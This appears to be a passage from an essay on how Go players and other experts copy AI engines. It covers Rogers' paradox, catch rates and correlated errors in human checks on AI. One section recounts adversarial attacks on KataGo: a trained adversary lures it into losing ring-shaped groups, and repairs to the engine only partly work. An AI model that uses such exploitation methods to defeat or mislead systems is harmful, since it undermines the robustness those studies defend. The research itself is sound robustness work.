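Experts copy estimates as well as moves. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, saw up to three other people's answers and could then revise their own. Under many conditions, a model in which people favour tightly clustered answers fitted the data better than models in which they take an average. Favouring the cluster gives a dissenter less influence than averaging does. If three colleagues put White's winning chances at 45%, 47%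 and 80%, someone who averages their answers will say 57%, while someone who goes with the cluster will say about 46%, ignoring the third colleague's estimate.

### When everyone copies the same model

People with a prestige bias copy whoever is most respected, however common or rare that person's behaviour is. The amount of variety that survives then depends on how many people are respected enough to be copied.

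Suppose players use 200 patterns equally often. Each newcomer picks one of M esteemed players at random and copies that player's single favourite pattern. Two newcomers have a 1/M chance of copying the same player, in which case they use the same pattern. If they copy different players, there is a 1/200 chance that those players share a favourite. The expected HHI after one round is therefore 1/M + (1 − 1/M)/200.

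| Number of players copied | Expected HHI | Effective number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 167 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 67 |
| 20 | 0.055 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.204 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When everyone copies a single model, 199 rival openings disappear in one round, even if nobody prefers popular moves. Conformist bias took six rounds to nearly eliminate one.

An engine is a single model of this kind, and players in every country can consult it. But it shows several good moves in most positions, so the profession can keep as many patterns as the engine rates as good. Choi and colleagues found that the number of effective patterns in Go fell to about 20. That would fit a profession that copies 20 leading players, each with one favourite, or one that copies a single engine that rates 20 patterns as good.

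Researchers can't easily tell from records which bias people have. Conformist bias produces an S-shaped curve when the chance of copying a behaviour is plotted against its popularity, so researchers have often looked for that curve. Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 individuals with two possible behaviours and got the same curve from individuals who copied at random from a fixed group of five. A small group tends to be more uniform than the population it comes from, just as two coins are more likely than ten to all land the same way up. The curve also appeared when individuals preferred one behaviour. Denton and colleagues cite later simulations, with different and possibly more realistic assumptions, in which a preference no longer produced the curve and a fixed group produced only a faint one. The curve is therefore some evidence of conformist bias, but it doesn't rule out the alternatives.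 Engine moves would be particularly difficult to interpret, since they come from an esteemed source, many players use them, and they are usually better.

### Copying among Go professionals before the engines

Go players were copying one another's first moves decades before superhuman engines existed. *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior* (Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath, 2014) examines why players did or did not put their first stone on a 4-4 point. It analyses 31,137 games from 1956 to 2009 in which 207 professionals played Black.

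The move became popular because of the Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki, who began to use it in a new way in 1968. Over the next five years he won 64% of his games as Black, compared with an average of 61.5%. By 1977, 78% of all games began on a 4-4 point. White players looked for better replies and found several. In the late 1960s nearly 80% of them had given the same reply, but by 1977 only about 30% did. Black then won less often with the 4-4 point than with its main rival, and the move was played less before peaking again at 82% in 1996. Copying in the 1970s therefore made White's replies more varied, even as it made Black's first moves more alike.

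The researchers then estimated what influenced each player's choice. When half of other players' recent games had begun on a 4-4 point, an average player chose it 53.2% of the time. When 60% had, this rose to 59.0%, or to 61.4% if the move had also been winning ten percentage points more often than the alternative. The move's popularity among other players mattered about as much as the player's own recent habits.

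These figures show that players copied, but not that they had a conformist bias in the strict sense, because when the move's popularity rose by ten points, the average player's chance of choosing it rose by less than six points. Beheim and colleagues also can't tell whether players imitated successful moves or successful people, or whether those who took up the 4-4 point used it as Takemiya did or found their own uses for it.

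Players differed widely in how closely their first moves followed the rest of the profession. Lee Sedol, who later complained about copying moves from an answer key, was among those who followed it most closely. Takemiya ignored it almost completely and opened on a 4-4 point in all but six of his 520 games as Black. South Koreans followed the profession more than average and Japanese players less, though the two groups overlapped a great deal. Players aged 14 to 18 followed it most. Young professionals also improved most after the engines arrived. This may be because they are more willing to learn from any outside source, but they may also just learn faster.

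### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers found that a group that can copy need not do better than one that can't, even though copying saves effort. He imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose members must match their behaviour to a changing environment. Some learn individually, by trial and error, and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

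In a slightly simplified version of his model, the right behaviour brings a benefit b and a wrong one brings nothing. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but learning uses up a fraction c of that benefit. The environment changes between generations with probability u, and every change makes the old behaviour wrong.

Let k be the fraction of the population that copies, and q the chance that a copier is right. The person a copier imitates was either an individual learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability q. The copied behaviour still works if the environment has not changed since. Therefore

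q = (1 − u)[(1 − k) + kq]

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − k) / (1 − (1 − u)k)

Suppose u = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 0.2. An individual learner always earns 0.8, while a copier earns q on average.

| Fraction copying | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
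| 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they could copy has checked the environment recently. Others therefore start copying too, and the information they pass on gets older. Copying stops spreading when 56% of the population copies, because copiers then do no better than individual learners. The average payoff is then 0.8, exactly what it would be if no one could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

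The population would do slightly better, at 0.82, if only a third of its members copied. But copiers would then do better than individual learners, so more people would switch to copying. Individual learners supply fresh information that everyone can use, but only they bear the burden of gathering it.

Copying has also made the population less accurate. When everyone learned individually, everyone was right. Now 89% are right, made up of the 44% who learn individually and four-fifths of the copiers. The copiers save just enough effort to offset what they lose by being wrong.

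Rogers listed features missing from his model that might make copying more useful. In the model, copiers don't seek out successful people or better behaviours, no one improves on what they copied, and no one chooses how to learn according to the information available. He also warned that the model is a poor guide where the success of a behaviour depends on how many others use it, as with many openings in Go and chess. The model fits doctors better, because they must keep up with changing diseases and treatments.

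### An engine that does not need human learners

We can now add an engine to the example. It is free to consult, is right 95% of the time and, like AlphaGo Zero, gets its answers without human help. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Anyone who copies the engine earns 0.95 on average, compared with 0.8 from individual learning. Copying an older colleague who copied the engine is right only 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, so everyone copies the engine directly, and the average payoff rises from 0.8 to 0.95. In Rogers' model, copying stopped spreading because it left fewer people worth copying. The engine's advice remains just as good when everyone copies it, so individual learning disappears.

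This is a real improvement, and even accuracy has gone up, from 89% to 95%. But the errors are distributed differently. In Rogers' model, 44% of the population always found the right behaviour, whatever mistakes the others made. With the engine, everyone is wrong together 5% of the time, and no one is doing the work that would reveal the error.

Someone who went back to individual learning would earn 0.15 less per round (0.8 instead of 0.95). But in a population of 1,000, if she could persuade the others whenever the engine was wrong, they would together earn about 50 units more per round (0.05 × 999).

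In this model, people have less reason to learn individually as the engine becomes more accurate, because individual learning is worthwhile only if its cost, c, is smaller than the engine's error rate. That means c would have to be below 0.05 if the engine is right 95% of the time, and below 0.01 if it is right 99% of the time.

The weakest assumption is that an individual learner always finds the right answer. A Go professional who disagrees with an engine is usually mistaken, and colleagues would have good reason not to believe her. The loss of individual learners is serious only if the engine makes errors that a person working independently would find.

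### An AI that learns from its users

Many AI systems learn largely from human writing, so they depend on human learners in a way that AlphaGo Zero did not. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people who could learn individually, copy each other or copy an AI. At each step there was a 1% chance that the best behaviour would change. Learning individually worked about 63% of the time after a penalty was included, and copying carried no penalty. After each step, the AI was updated to match the population's average.

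The paradox recurred, with people doing no better in the long run than if they could only learn individually, even when the researchers made copying the AI easier or more reliable than copying another person. An AI like this can only pass on what people have discovered, and fewer people try to discover anything themselves as it becomes easier to use.

The researchers then tried several remedies. One was to withhold the AI whenever people could expect to do better by learning individually. This greatly reduced reliance on the AI but left the long-run average unchanged. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about guiding people's choices. In a related study, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, they report resolving a variant of the paradox by helping simulated agents narrow down which ways of learning to use. They also show that choosing carefully among agents helps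 only when the agents differ in ability or cost, so it makes no difference whom one asks in a profession whose members have all become alike.

Updating the AI more often helped only up to a point. Rare updates did harm, especially when the world changed quickly.

Collins and colleagues found a large improvement when the AI learned about the world for itself, provided this took little effort and the AI was usually right. This case is the closest to a Go engine, and the result agrees with the 0.95 example. But when the AI's learning took little effort and often failed, people ended up worse off unless they judged its answers critically.

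In a final set of simulations, each time people learned from the AI, their success rate at learning on their own fell by a tenth, so ten uses would reduce it from 66% to 23%. The population then knew less in the long run than it would have without this loss. When people could also learn from each other, at a larger penalty, they shifted towards human teachers and knowledge stayed high. Knowledge also recovered in simulations that phased the AI out after a time. The researchers assumed the 10% loss and did not measure it in real people, so the simulations show the consequences of such a loss but not its actual size.

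### Copying first and testing afterwards

Each person in Rogers' model can learn in only one way for life. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* uses his paradox as an example of what can go wrong when researchers model people too simply. Real people can copy something, see whether it works and reconsider if it doesn't.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) call this *critical social learning*. They found that it always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning, and that once it is common, other strategies can't displace it. The exceptions are when copying is very unreliable or takes much more time or effort than learning individually, or when the environment is extremely variable. In the simulation in *Rogers paradox a solution*, critical learners came to make up almost the whole population, and the average payoff rose above that of individual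 learners. Collins and colleagues found that critical social learning also helped people who learn from an AI, though less when the world changed very fast.

Suppose everyone is a critical learner in the example with u = 0.1 and c = 0.2. The whole previous generation was right, and copying it works nine times out of ten, giving the full payoff of 1. The tenth time, people notice the failure and find the right answer, which reduces their payoff by 0.2. The average payoff is 0.98, compared with 0.95 from copying the engine blindly. Critical learners who copy the engine average 0.99.

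But all these models assume that people can tell when a copied behaviour is wrong. The program in *Rogers paradox a solution* compares each copied behaviour with the correct one, so its critical learners never mistake a bad copy for a good one. This assumption is reasonable for food that makes an animal ill, but much less reasonable for a Go move whose fault might show only a hundred moves later, and only against an opponent strong enough to exploit it.

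Suppose that people recognise only a fraction d of the engine's errors, which is their catch rate. Their average payoff is then 0.95 + 0.04d before subtracting the effort of checking. At d = 1 they earn 0.99, and at d = 0 they are no better off than blind copiers. Examining each answer isn't worthwhile if the effort subtracts more than 0.04d from their payoff. With a catch rate of one-half, that limit is 0.02 per answer, a tenth of the effort of solving the problem themselves. Critical learning is therefore a good answer to Rogers' paradox, but it works with an engine only if checking takes little effort and people can still recognise mistakes.

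Rogers' copiers imitate anyone in the population, but people often learn from those around them. According to *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009), copying can spread when individuals copy their neighbours, even if it lowers the average payoff below that of individual learners. Critical learners solve this problem in this setting too.

### Why partly separated groups can find more

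Partly isolated groups can keep ideas that a single large community would drop too soon. Suppose the established opening wins half its games, and players will keep a new one if it wins at least half of its trial games. They can pool 80 trial games, or split into four groups that each play 20 and decide separately.

| | One community, 80 games | Four groups, 20 games each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone drops a good opening (wins 55%) | 16% | 0.4% |
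| Chance that someone keeps a poor opening (wins 45%) | 22% | 88% |

A single group rejects the good opening through bad luck about a quarter of the time, but all four groups are very unlikely to reject it. Once a united community has rejected it, nobody plays it any more, so no new games can correct the mistake. However, separate groups can also go on playing poor openings, so they have to compare results at some point.

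In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied the same problem among scientists choosing between two theories. He found that a community can keep both theories under test for long enough either by limiting how much its members communicate or by having members who start with very strong beliefs. If it does both, the scientists keep disagreeing and never settle on the truth. Diversity helps when it lasts until the evidence is good enough and then disappears.

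Separation can also help when a discovery requires combining ideas from different lines of work. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, gave groups of equal size a computer-based task with many possible paths to a solution. In fully connected groups, participants copied whoever was doing best, and variety collapsed. Partly connected groups explored more paths and combined their findings into complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

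Populations can also be too separated. In the computer simulations in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), complex techniques accumulated fastest at an intermediate level of separation. Well-connected populations had too little variety to build on, while very fragmented ones could not retain complex techniques. Similarly, in the theoretical work that Beheim reviews, a large but mostly unconnected population can have a smaller effective size than a small, moderately connected one.

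More communication is often better. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-examined Zollman's result and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, that is, when the options are close in quality and there is little data on each. As the table shows, if the new opening won 70% of its games, a community with 80 trial games would almost never reject it, so separation would only delay its spread. Choosing between two good openings in Go is hard in this sense, because their win rates may differ by only a percentage point or two.

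Go had already lost most of its small, separate communities of players before the engines arrived. Even if those communities had survived, any that studied with KataGo would tend to drop the same openings for the same reason. Separately trained engines might restore some independence, since AlphaZero's chess training runs did not all settle on the same defence to the Ruy Lopez.

### Whether people keep what a machine discovers

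Most of these models assume that people can reproduce whatever they copy. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with transmission chains, in which each participant learns from the one before. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), they put an algorithm into chains of people doing a planning task. The people immediately after the algorithm did better, but the gain soon disappeared further down the chain because people drifted back to their own habits of solving such problems.

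A later study by Brinkmann and colleagues, *Experimental evidence for the propagation and preservation of machine discoveries in human populations* (2025), found that people kept a strategy discovered by a machine when it was hard for them to find on their own, possible for them to learn, and clearly better than what they had been doing.

In such a chain, a strategy survives only if people can learn it from other people. Moves that nobody understands would tend to drop out, and the original variety could return. Go professionals don't depend on a chain, because each new generation can learn from the engine directly. A corner pattern can therefore stay in use for decades even if no player can explain it to a pupil.

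## Where engines are wrong and how people found out

A corner pattern nobody can explain is a problem only if the engine is wrong about it. Go engines make mistakes that people can see, and an ordinary amateur can easily recognise the most serious one known.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for KataGo's mistakes by training another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers.

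The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. After the researchers added a simple restriction on KataGo's passing, this adversary lost every game, and they trained a new one against the corrected KataGo.

The new adversary exploited a more serious flaw. It builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and loses the game when the adversary captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

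Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts a group's empty neighbouring points by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the information could keep circulating, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

An engine's strength depends on its number of visits, roughly how many positions it examines before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, but at that level it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. More search helps, but in five positions from lost games, KataGo chose a losing move even after a billion visits.

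The adversary itself plays Go badly. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about the level of a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

Another of the researchers, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

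Other people have since used the strategy against several more engines. A player who doubted KataGo's evaluation of a ring and checked it with Leela Zero might therefore have got the same wrong answer. Independent agreement usually suggests that an answer is right, as with the openings that AlphaZero and chess players both found, but here separately trained engines made the same mistake.

Go players had been studying with engines for about five years by then, but they had not picked up this mistake. That counts against the argument's third premise, that experts' errors come to match the AI's. But rings are rare in normal games, so players had little opportunity to copy KataGo's mistake about them. They see its evaluations of corner patterns every day, and would be much more likely to absorb a mistake there. Researchers could also usefully test whether the professionals who train most with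 engines recognise the danger to a ring as quickly as other players do.

### Why a machine found the flaw first

KataGo had been available since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either flaw before their adversaries did. This gives us less reason to expect human tradition to expose an engine's mistakes. People knew enough to see that the ring was in danger, but they almost never reached a position where that knowledge mattered. The adversary reached one by playing moves that a trained player would reject.

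One of the researchers, Michael Dennis, inspired the project by constructing a position that KataGo misplayed. In a hand-made position printed in the paper, Black can always win by connecting two of its groups whenever White tries to separate them, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

People also knew of other weaknesses. Engines misjudge ladders, long diagonal chases across the board that beginners learn to work out move by move. They sometimes miss that a very large group is about to die, and they misplay some variations of a complicated corner pattern called the Flying Dagger. KataGo has special code to help with ladders and with counting a group's empty neighbouring points, and its training includes many Flying Dagger variations. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that members of an online computer Go group still look for positions that KataGo gets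 wrong, usually very complicated fights over whether a group can survive.

So players can find engine errors without a machine search, but they had not found one that let a weak player beat KataGo almost every time. The episode is clearer evidence for deliberately attacking an engine than for waiting for experienced players to notice its mistakes.

Most engine errors are probably harder for people to recognise than the ring. Wang and colleagues point out that even the best engines fall well short of perfect play and quite often make mistakes in complex positions. Someone shown one of those mistakes might need a stronger engine to see what was wrong.

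### Attempts to repair the engine

In December 2022, KataGo began training on ring positions that Wu had selected by hand. Only 0.08% of its training games started from them, but within months the original adversary had stopped winning when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired network by forming the ring slightly differently.

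In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair on later networks and tried two of their own. In one, they trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new engine around a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. KataGo's network worked mainly with small neighbouring areas, which might have caused the miscounting.

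The table shows how often adversaries still won by capturing a ring.

| Repair | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

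These figures show that each repaired engine remained vulnerable at a high level of search. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the figures can't be used to tell which repair works best.

The repairs still made some attacks much harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended engine. The adversary won 81% of games when the engine used 512 visits, but only 4% when the engine used 4,096.

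The December 2023 network also had a different flaw. An adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to recapture one stone, but the rules forbade it because the move would have repeated an earlier board position.

People find the different rings much alike and about equally easy to defend. The repaired networks could handle rings like those in their training but not new variations. Mina, the player who memorised an invasion without its reason, had the same problem when an extra stone appeared.

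Since the vision transformer failed too, the original type of network can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes. A program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that neither side would choose, so they recommend more varied training. A profession that learns from a single engine has a similar problem, because nobody plays the unusual moves that would reveal a mistake.

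The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and there seems to be no published test of later ones. KataGo's current networks may be safer, but the record of earlier repairs gives reason to doubt it. People have also beaten repaired versions. In a March 2024 game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network, although the network was playing without search.

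### Lee Sedol's fourth game

Lee Sedol's win against AlphaGo on 13 March 2016 is the best-known case of a player who learned without strong engines beating one in an official game. In *8 years later*, Lee recalls that he had only played against people before that match. He lost the first three games, then won the fourth after playing move 78, which admirers call "God's Touch".

Lee won this game without help from a machine search, so his win is better evidence for unaided human judgement than the ring is. But any player rated about 240 Elo points below an opponent would be expected to win about one game in five, however they had trained. Kim Seul-gi reports in *Lee Sedol* that Lee credited luck when he discussed the game on television in 2020.

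That version of AlphaGo was also much weaker than its successors. Lee found a winning move in one game, whereas Pelrine had a method that worked repeatedly. No engine-trained professional played a match against the same version, so we can't tell whether Lee's independence from engines gave him an advantage.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Ten years later, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He began each game with two stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

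Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). KataGo had made a strange move at the start. Morse, drawing on Shin's remarks after the game, told Lantz that Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him. Shin played too cautiously, then attacked too aggressively to make up for it.

On 19 July Shin won by 4.5 points. He chose the Flying Dagger, a sequence that fills a large area early and leaves an opponent less room to catch up. Morse says Shin played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers.

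He won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. This time he avoided major fights and built territory steadily.

Few people had expected this. Morse says that FineArt, another strong engine, wins about 90% of casual games in which it gives professionals two stones. With only a 10% chance in each game against KataGo, Shin would have had about a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three. His chances were probably better, partly because he is the strongest player in the world and had far more time than players get in those casual games. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games.

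### Why the wins do not show that KataGo was wrong

Shin started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). His win was therefore consistent with that assessment. KataGo still reduced his lead in both games he won, by about 14 points in the second and 7 in the third.

When KataGo loses a game after losing a ring of stones, the loss shows that it misjudged the position, because it had estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. A handicap win alone can't show this.

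In the Busan Ilbo's *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”* (2026), Shin says he does not see his result as a win and that games on even terms are still too hard for people. But he came away confident that the gap with AI can narrow.

### Copying the opponent's moves

Live in the Future's blog post *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* reports that Shin said copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and frequent, easy losses, and that building the game in his own style mattered more. The post cites no interview, but in the Busan Ilbo Shin similarly says that AI is something to understand rather than imitate. The "frequent" losses were presumably in practice, since he lost only once in the series.

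Copying could fail even if every copied move is the best on the board, because a person who copies the first move of a fight has to finish it alone against an opponent that is better at fighting.

Suppose Shin can play quietly or fight. Quiet play loses 12 points to KataGo on average, and fighting loses only 10, but the results of fights vary much more. If the results follow a bell curve, his chances are:

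| Style | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance of winning with an 18-point lead | Chance of winning with no lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 12 points | 6 points | 84% | 2% |
| Fighting | 10 points | 15 points | 70% | 25% |

With the handicap, Shin should play quietly, even though fighting loses fewer points on average. In an even game he should fight, because quiet play would almost certainly lose. His success with a quiet style therefore doesn't mean that it would help him without the handicap.

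The blog post goes further and claims that Shin won by abandoning what he had learned from KataGo. That is hard to reconcile with the second game, in which he relied on a long sequence memorised from KataGo. It seems more likely that he copied the engine where he knew the whole sequence and avoided doing so where he would have had to improvise in a complicated fight.

Morse thinks that Shin was better than KataGo at working out sequences of moves, but much worse at judging which of the resulting positions was best. This is one teacher's impression of three games. If he is right, people are most likely to catch an engine's mistake when they can prove it by playing out the moves, as they can with a ring, and much less likely to catch it when the engine wrongly prefers one quiet position to another.

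## What makes a human check independent

A player must suspect that an engine has made a mistake before she can prove it. If she has learned to judge positions as the engine does, she may never check for one. Her playing strength is a poor measure of how likely she is to notice the engine's mistakes, because copying the engine can make her stronger and also less likely to notice them.

### Catch rates and false alarms

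A checker's catch rate is the share of an AI system's errors for which her own answer is right. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, says whether each one shows a tumour, and gets 50 wrong. A doctor reads the same scans without seeing its answers. She is wrong on 20% of the scans the AI gets right and 20% of the scans it gets wrong. She therefore judges 40 of those 50 scans correctly, a catch rate of 80%.

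She also disagrees with the AI on 190 scans that it read correctly. We have to count these false alarms because a checker can catch many errors just by objecting often. Someone who objects to every verdict catches 100% of the errors, and someone who tosses a coin catches 50%, but their objections don't help us tell which verdicts are wrong. An objection is evidence of an error only if the checker objects more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The doctor objects to 80% of the AI's wrong readings and 20% of its correct ones, so 17% of her objections point to real errors, whereas the AI misread 5% of all the scans.

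The hospital should send the 230 disputed scans for closer examination rather than let her overrule the AI. Most of her objections are mistaken, so letting her overrule it would raise the error rate from 5% to 20%. If closer examination always gives the correct reading, the only errors left will be on the 10 scans that she and the AI both misread.

### How an expert can improve and become a worse checker

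Now suppose the doctor adopts the AI's verdict in a random 80% of cases and judges the rest herself. Her error rate falls to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. But she can catch the AI's errors only in the 20% of cases she still judges, so her catch rate falls to 0.2 × 80% = 16%.

| AI verdicts she adopts | Her error rate | Her catch rate | Scans she disputes | Errors left after examining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
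| None | 20% | 80% | 230 | 10 |
| Half | 12.5% | 40% | 115 | 30 |
| 80% | 8% | 16% | 46 | 42 |
| All | 5% | 0% | 0 | 50 |

As a doctor copies more of the AI's answers, her accuracy record improves, but she contributes less as a checker. A hospital that ranked its doctors by accuracy would give the top rank to the one who copies every answer.

Improvement isn't harmful in itself. If she had studied the AI's verdicts, learned to read scans better and picked up none of its mistakes, she could also have an error rate of 8%, and her catch rate would be 92%. We can't tell from her accuracy alone whether she has picked up the AI's mistakes.

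The example assumes that she copies at random, but a sensible person defers mostly when she is unsure. This works well only if the AI is reliable in the cases that people find doubtful. Suppose half the scans are easy and she never misreads them, while she misreads 40% of the hard half. If the AI's errors fall evenly on both halves, she can adopt its verdict on the hard scans only. Her error rate is then 2.5%, lower than either of them achieves alone, and she still catches half of the AI's errors. But if all the AI's errors are on hard scans, she catches none of them this way, whereas she would have caught 60% by judging every scan herself.

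### How accuracy and correlation determine the catch rate

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two judges are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and only the first term remains. Dividing the result by the AI's error rate gives the share of its errors that the checker also makes, and the catch rate is 1 minus that share.

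For the doctor who copies 80% of the AI's verdicts, r is 0.64. She and the AI are both wrong in 4.2% of cases. These cases make up 84% of the AI's errors, so the formula gives the same catch rate of 16%.

Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two judges with error rates of 5% and 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases, but if the errors overlap as much as possible, both are wrong in 5%. The less accurate judge could therefore catch 90% of the other's errors or none of them, with no change in either one's accuracy.

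A given correlation between human and AI errors weakens the human check more when the AI is more accurate. With r = 0.1, a doctor who is wrong 20% of the time catches 63% of the errors of an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, but only 40% of the errors of one that is wrong 1% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the highest possible correlation also falls, from 0.46 to 0.20. Still, a modest correlation doesn't guarantee a good check on a very accurate system.

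### Two checkers, or ten

When there is more than one checker, how much they differ from each other also matters. This variety is separate from their competence and from their independence of the AI. In each row of the next table, two doctors start with the same skill as before.

| How the doctors' errors arise | Catch rate of each | Chance that at least one is right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
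| Independently of the AI and each other | 80% | 96% |
| Independently of the AI, but always on the same scans | 80% | 80% |
| Each adopts the AI's verdict in a separate random 80% of cases | 16% | 29% |
| Both adopt the AI's verdict in the same 80% of cases | 16% | 19% |

Doctors who had the same teacher might resemble the second row. Asking a second one adds little to the first one's opinion, but any one of them is still a good check on the AI. Go professionals who all accept the same corner patterns without checking them would be closer to the last row, where a second opinion is nearly useless.

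Adding more people can partly make up for copying if they copy in different cases. Ten doctors like those in the third row would have an 83% chance of including someone who is right when the AI is wrong. But at least one of them would also object in 34% of the cases where the AI is right. One doctor who copied nothing would catch the AI's errors at nearly the same rate, with far fewer false alarms.

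### Condorcet's theorem and what copying does to it

The usual mathematical argument for consulting many people is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct. If all the voters are equally likely to be right, with a probability above one-half, and their errors are independent, then a majority becomes more reliable as voters join. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as their number grows. (The group must have an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

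Nine independent doctors who are each wrong 20% of the time would reach a wrong majority verdict in only 2% of cases. Their majority verdict would be wrong less often than the AI, although each doctor alone is much worse than the AI.

If each of the nine doctors adopts the AI's verdict in a separate random 80% of cases, each is wrong less often than before, in only 8% of cases, but their majority is wrong more often than before, in 5% of cases. When the AI is wrong, each doctor has a 16% chance of being right, and a majority of the nine has a chance of less than 1%. Voting makes things worse in these cases because, by Condorcet's theorem, adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

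*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a model with the same structure, in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with a certain probability and otherwise judges alone. A large enough group still gets the right answer if that probability is below Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the margin by which people judging alone favour the right answer over a wrong one. For the doctors, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the limit is 37.5%. Below that limit, each doctor is right more than half the time even when the AI is wrong, so the majority can outvote its errors. A profession can therefore copy the AI fairly often and still correct it collectively, but not nearly as often as 80% of the time.

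People can make correlated errors without influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that shared evidence, concepts or methods also correlate errors. Learning from the same AI system has this effect too.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

When judges give numerical estimates, such as White's chances of winning, we can work out how much correlation costs. Suppose that each judge's error has variance v and that the errors of every pair have correlation r. The average of n estimates then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well:

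m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/r, which is 2.

The formula assumes that all judges are equally reliable, every pair is equally correlated, and we average their judgements without weighting. It also measures only how much the judges differ from each other. Ten doctors from one school might count as 1.8 independent doctors, but each could still catch 80% of an AI's errors.

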